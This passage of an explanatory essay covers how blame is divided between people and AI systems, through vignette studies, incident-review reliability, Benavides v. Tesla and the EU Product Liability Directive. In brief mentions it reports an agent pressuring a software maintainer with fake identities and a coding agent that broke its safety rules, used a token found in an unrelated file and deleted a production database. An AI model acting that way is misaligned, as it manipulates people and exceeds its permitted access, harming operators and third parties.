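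Judgements also depend on who else appears in the story. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had ignored or skipped safety tests, participants held the developer highly responsible and lowered their ratings of the user, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. In another study the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame on a user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28, though the two ratings came from separate groups of participants. Shapley shares have a similar problem, because they also change when someone lists one contributor as two. A vendor's description of its product could therefore affect how much blame the customer gets.

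### When the judge took part

People who judge an incident may have been involved in it, as a supervisor or colleague. In their fourth study, Nyilasy and colleagues asked some participants to imagine themselves in the team and others to judge an employee called Jo. The first group gave themselves 8 to 10 points less than the second gave Jo. Having an AI teammate had about the same effect in both groups, 10.3 points for oneself and 9.0 for Jo, so involvement does not explain why the experiments disagree.

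*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied 26 people who performed a role, rather than imagining one, in a naval battle game. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use in defence and another how many in attack, and the effects of each decision appeared only later. The timing of the defence affected the score most. Yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late and left their defence unchanged.

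Parakh and Feigh conclude from changes in players' strategy that the players attributed the failure to the wrong adviser. That is plausible, but they did not ask players whom they blamed. A player may have known that the defence was weak and delayed the attack to keep aircraft in reserve. The experiment is better evidence that people learn the wrong lesson when feedback comes late than that they blame the wrong party.

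People's prior beliefs about AI also affect whom they blame. In a study of 48 people (Gonzalez, Amo and Smith, 2026, *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*), those who expected automation to be perfect blamed the human analyst less and the AI more. An organisation might therefore get a different answer if its most enthusiastic AI user reviews an incident than if a sceptic does.

### From vignettes to real investigations

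A vignette can isolate the effect of calling one party an AI by keeping everything else the same, which is impossible in a real incident. But participants are given the facts, whereas an investigator has to establish them, and the HFACS studies suggest that much of the disagreement arises in establishing the facts. Participants also spend minutes on a case, face no consequences and have no colleagues to challenge them.

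Awad and colleagues acknowledge that people may respond differently to real events. They note that studies finding large differences between real and hypothetical responses mostly concern what people would do themselves, not how they judge others. That makes the results more relevant to public opinion, and perhaps to jurors, than to a safety board with months of evidence. Professional training may reduce the human penalty, but the anaesthetists' ratings are a reason not to assume so. To test this directly, researchers could give experienced investigators two versions of the same file, with the faulty advice coming from an AI in one and from a junior colleague in the other.

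### What structure can improve

Coders agree more when they have training and clear categories. Cohen and colleagues found higher reliability where coders had more training and kept to the original HFACS scheme. In *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026), two analysts with a coding manual classified 59 events by whether the procedure, the interface or both had contributed, and reached a kappa of 0.82 to 0.89. Some of their eight disagreements arose because a report mentioned a flaw in the interface without making clear whether it had contributed to the event. A manual can't supply that information, and in a joint error, whether a flaw contributed may be what the parties dispute.

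Averaging more reviewers' judgments reduces random disagreement, but few hospitals could spare enough doctors to do this for one death. To reach a reliability of 0.7, the averaging formula requires about 15 reviewers if the reliability of a single reviewer is 0.14, and nine or ten if it is 0.2.

To limit hindsight bias, an organisation can give reviewers only the information the person had at the time, mix the case with others that ended well, and reveal the outcome later. This is easier for a scan than for an agent's transcript, because being asked to review a transcript already suggests that something went wrong.

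Reviewers can also agree because their rules settled the disputed question in advance. Under one manual, they might have to pick the earliest error, and under another, the last missed check. Kappa could be close to 1 in both cases, even though reviewers using different manuals would blame different parties. An organisation that reports high agreement should therefore publish the rule its reviewers followed and the ratings they gave before discussing the case.

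## How courts divide fault between a user and an AI's maker

A court has to decide who pays even when nobody can be sure what caused the harm. If the evidence is inconclusive, the party with the burden of proof loses, and that is normally the injured person who brought the claim. In most American civil cases, the standard of proof is a probability above one half. Tesla (2025) quoted a Florida precedent under which a judge must rule for the defendant when the probabilities are "at best evenly balanced". If the claim succeeds, a jury applying comparative fault divides the damages by percentage among those who contributed to the harm.

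Under these rules, a court would treat both the AI's error and the radiologist's error as causes in the missed-cancer example, because each was more likely than not necessary for the miss. It would not discount for uncertainty. If the court compared the radiologist with an ordinary reader who checks only half the time, the probability that the radiologist's error was necessary would fall below one half, and the radiologist would owe nothing.

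Only people and organisations can be assigned a percentage of the fault, because an AI system is not a legal person. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, defended this view at a Reuters event in September 2026. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes him as saying he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He added that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions.

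That is not always so, since nobody told Mythos 5 to pressure a software maintainer with fake identities. But people can be responsible for what a disobedient agent does. Brinsa gives the example of PocketOS, a small software company whose coding agent deleted its production database in about nine seconds. The agent broke its written safety rules, but it used an access token it had found in an unrelated file, and the cloud platform did not require confirmation. Ferguson's remarks suggest how his agency may treat such cases, but they have no legal force.

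### The crash on Card Sound Road

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to quantify each side's share of the fault. The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers the car and controls its speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator, and the car was going 62 mph when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

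McGee's inattention easily passes the but-for test. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been watching, and both sides agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

Tesla's contribution was much harder to establish. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound a warning or brake. McGee had also received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months he had owned the car. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. These records support both sides, because they show that McGee ignored warnings and that Tesla recorded his misuse without significantly restricting him.

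The plaintiffs argued that the car's design lacked three features. Each implies a different counterfactual.

| Missing feature | How it might have prevented the crash | Tesla's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on where Autopilot works | McGee would have had to drive without it on Card Sound Road | He knew the junction and would have been just as reckless |
| Better monitoring of the driver | The car would have noticed that he was not watching the road | His hands were on the wheel, and more alerts would not have changed his behaviour |
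| Automatic braking for hazards outside the lane | The car would have braked for the Tahoe | No car on sale in 2019 could have avoided the crash |

The plaintiffs' experts could not say for certain what McGee would have done in a different car. Alan Moore conceded that McGee could have been distracted by his phone and crashed even without Autopilot. Mary Cummings agreed that any claim about whether he would still have used his phone was speculative. But she thought changes Tesla made in a later recall would "probably" have prevented the crash, because the car would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day. The civil standard of proof requires only that a claim is probably true, but a court must also decide whether an expert has good grounds for saying so, and Tesla argued that neither expert did.

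The plaintiffs' best answer was that Autopilot had helped cause McGee's inattention. He testified that he knew he was responsible for the car but expected Autopilot to help if he made a mistake, and Insurance Journal quoted him as saying, "I do feel like it failed me". McGee was describing his own automation bias, though he also had an obvious reason to want to share the blame. Judge Beth Bloom considered his account enough to put the question to a jury, and ruled before the trial that his admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

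### Data that Tesla had all along

The plaintiffs nearly went to trial without the best record of what the car had detected. After a crash, a Tesla normally compiles a "snapshot" of its data and sends it to the company, which can use it to make a video of what the car's systems detected. The plaintiffs began asking for this material in May 2023, and Tesla replied that it had never received the snapshot.

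In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the complete snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. According to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, an outside hacker known as greentheonly recovered it from a forensic copy. The plaintiffs also said that log data Tesla had failed to hand over would show the radar detecting the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away. At 62 mph, that is almost four seconds before impact.

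The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding and trying to destroy the evidence, and asked the judge to treat Autopilot as defective without a trial on that question. Judge Bloom refused in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). She found that Tesla had been negligent, but not that it had withheld the data wilfully, and ordered it to pay the costs it had caused. The order came almost six years after the crash. Plaintiffs who could not afford experts, or whose car had been scrapped, might never have learned that the data existed.

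### How 33% became $243 million

In August 2025, after a three-week trial and less than a day of deliberation, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It also valued each claimant's losses, and Tesla's compensatory damages were 33% of that value.

| Claimant | Full compensatory damages | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's estate | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
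| Total | $129 million | $42.6 million |

McGee's share came to about $86 million. He had already settled with the plaintiffs, so he was not a defendant. Tesla did not have to make up any difference between his share and what he had paid.

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Punitive damages punish a defendant for its own conduct rather than compensate anyone for a loss, so there was no loss to divide, and McGee's driving does not change how badly Tesla behaved. Florida therefore requires "clear and convincing evidence" of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which is a higher standard of proof than for compensatory damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla, argues that punitive damages should not be available when someone else bears most of the responsibility.

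The percentage may still affect the punitive award, because Florida caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. If the cap is based on Tesla's own $42.6 million share, as the company argues, the limit is about $128 million and the award must fall by $72 million. If it is based on the full $129 million, the limit is $387 million and the award can stand. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages here to the amount of its $42.6 million share.

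Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal is still pending.

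If McGee had been the one suing, his 67% share of the fault would have barred him from recovering anything in most states, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. Those states reduce a claimant's damages in proportion to fault, but reject the claim entirely if the claimant's share exceeds a threshold of about half. In states without a threshold, a driver with 67% of the fault and $10 million in losses would collect $3.3 million from Tesla. Florida had no threshold at the time of the crash, but adopted one in 2023.

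### What does the 33% measure?

The jurors did not have to explain how they reached 33%, and nobody can work it out from the verdict. They may have compared how much each party contributed to the crash, how badly each had behaved, or both. They may also have compromised, for example between some jurors who wanted 50% and others who wanted 10%.

The figure is harder to interpret because the plaintiffs went to trial only on strict liability, under which a maker is liable for harm caused by a defective product even if the maker was not careless. The jury therefore had to compare McGee's fault with a product defect, and there is no common unit for measuring the two. The Washington Legal Foundation notes that the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability.

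A purely causal calculation would probably not assign Tesla 33% of the fault. Suppose an attentive driver would certainly have avoided the crash and a better design would also have prevented it. The driver's inattention and the design defect were then both necessary for the crash, so the Shapley value gives each party half. The same rule gives Tesla 33% only if a better design had just a 66% chance of preventing the crash. But once the jury has found that the defect probably caused the crash, the law treats this as certain. Reducing Tesla's share because of the remaining doubt would count that doubt twice.

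Tesla's objection to the jury's figure is no more precise. In its post-trial motion, Tesla argued that McGee was the only cause or that his share should at least be "much closer to 100% than 67%", but it offered no method for calculating a better figure.

Evidence about Tesla's conduct after the crash may also have affected its share of the fault. The plaintiffs' lawyers told the jury that Tesla's handling of the crash data showed that it knew it was guilty. Bloom had ruled that this evidence was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she allowed the argument on liability. Tesla's handling of the data after the crash had no effect on whether the car braked. If the argument raised Tesla's share from, say, 25% to 33%, it cost the company about $10 million in compensatory damages, and no one could tell that from the verdict.

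### How mock jurors respond to an AI's warning

Experiments can show how one detail affects jurors, even when real verdicts do not. In a 2025 NEJM AI study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 American adults judged an imaginary malpractice suit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the problem.

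| What the AI did | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI flagged it | 73% | 79% |

Participants were harsher when the radiologist had disagreed with a correct AI. They were little more lenient when the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, and the small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance.

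This asymmetry is partly reasonable. A radiologist who overrules a warning has more information than one who receives none. But the value of a warning depends on how often such warnings are false, and participants in the brain-bleed case became more lenient when the researchers told them the AI's error rates. A hospital defending a radiologist therefore needs to know how often the software's warnings are wrong, as well as what the software displayed for this patient.

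The participants did not deliberate together. They decided only whether the radiologist was liable, so the study cannot show how they would have divided damages between the radiologist and the software company.

### Why the jury could not read the NTSB's conclusions

An independent investigation could help a jury that has to choose between two sides' paid experts. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattentive drivers. It sent the recommendations to six companies, and Tesla did not respond. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* wanted to use the Board's reports on other crashes, but Judge Bloom ruled that the federal ban on using such reports in damages suits applies even when the suit is about a different accident. The ban also covers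 the reports' factual sections, according to Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025).

Congress wanted to keep the Board out of private lawsuits and to keep its opinions from influencing them too much. Manufacturers supply the Board with data and engineers, and would have reason to hold back if its conclusions could cost them $243 million. The Board also doesn't test its evidence by cross-examination, as a trial does, and when it determines "probable cause" it is answering a different question from the jury's. Jurors who read that the probable cause of a crash was a distracted driver might assume that the maker's share of the fault is small.

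The exclusion covers the Board's own reports but not the factual reports that its investigators write, which courts can admit. Bloom also let the plaintiffs use 211 crash reports from the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, but only to show that Tesla had notice of a possible danger. So juries can often learn the facts that an investigation uncovered, but each side has to hire experts to explain them.

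In June 2026 a Tesla left the road in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a woman. Her family sued both the driver and Tesla, and prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter. NTSB investigators have confirmed that the driver overrode the car's Full Self-Driving system, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. If the NTSB later names a probable cause, the same rule will prevent the jury in the family's suit from reading it.

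### The EU's answer to missing proof

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes it easier to sue when the maker has the evidence or the technology is hard to understand. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI systems. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to personal property or data, so the directive would not help a business whose AI agent deleted its database.

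The injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive helps in these ways:

- If the claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the claimant proves a defect and the harm is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court presumes the causal link.
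- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. A claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is too difficult.

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose a patient proves that diagnostic software was defective because it often missed cancers in dense tissue, and that it missed the patient's cancer in such tissue. A court would presume that the defect caused the harm, and the vendor would have to show, for example, that the radiologist would have missed the cancer anyway. Under the ordinary American rule, the patient would have to prove that the radiologist would otherwise have caught the cancer.

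The disclosure rule could also have changed the dispute over Tesla's data. Bloom declined to treat the car as defective partly because she found no bad faith. The directive's presumption of defect requires only a failure to disclose, so a company that loses a file through carelessness could face it. That gives makers a strong reason to search their servers properly. But courts may then find a defect because of bad record-keeping rather than bad design, so a finding that rests on the presumption is weak evidence about what caused an accident.

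### Should courts divide fault at all?

If nobody can say what 33% measures, one response is to stop asking juries for such numbers. Strict liability alone does not achieve this. *Benavides* was a strict-liability case, and the jury still had to divide the fault. Under strict liability, claimants don't have to prove that the maker was careless, but they still have to prove a defect and a causal link, and the rule does not settle who pays when a user also contributed.

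To avoid dividing the victim's compensation, the law also has to make one party liable for all of it. The EU directive does this for bystanders by keeping the maker fully liable even when a third party's conduct contributed to the harm. Under that rule, the *Benavides* jury's findings would have made Tesla liable for the full $129 million in compensation. Tesla could then have tried to recover part of that from McGee under national law. Someone might still have to work out percentages, but Tesla and McGee would bear the cost of that dispute instead of the victims.

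Makers' representatives object that this makes a company the insurer of its most reckless customers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that even the existing verdict will discourage companies from adding safety technology. It also points out that some features the plaintiffs wanted create risks. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it.

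The point about trade-offs is a good reason to be careful about what counts as a defect, but a weaker reason to reduce a bystander's compensation once a jury has found a defect. The prediction about innovation is uncertain, since a company that fears liability might drop its driver-assistance system or monitor drivers better. Dividing fault gives users a reason to be careful, but even without it, a careless driver can face a claim from the maker, a higher insurance premium or a criminal charge.

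The argument for dividing damages by fault is much stronger when the careless user is the one injured. If McGee had been hurt and Tesla had to pay for all his losses, the company would be paying for his decision to look for his phone at 62 mph. The EU directive lets courts reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was also at fault.

For such claims, how the law uses the percentage matters as much as how the jury chooses it. In a state that only reduces damages in proportion to fault, raising a driver's share from 49% to 51% lowers the recovery on a $10 million claim from $5.1 million to $4.9 million. In a state that bars claimants who are more than half at fault, the same change reduces it to nothing. Legislatures that expect juries to be imprecise should prefer proportional reduction without a bar.
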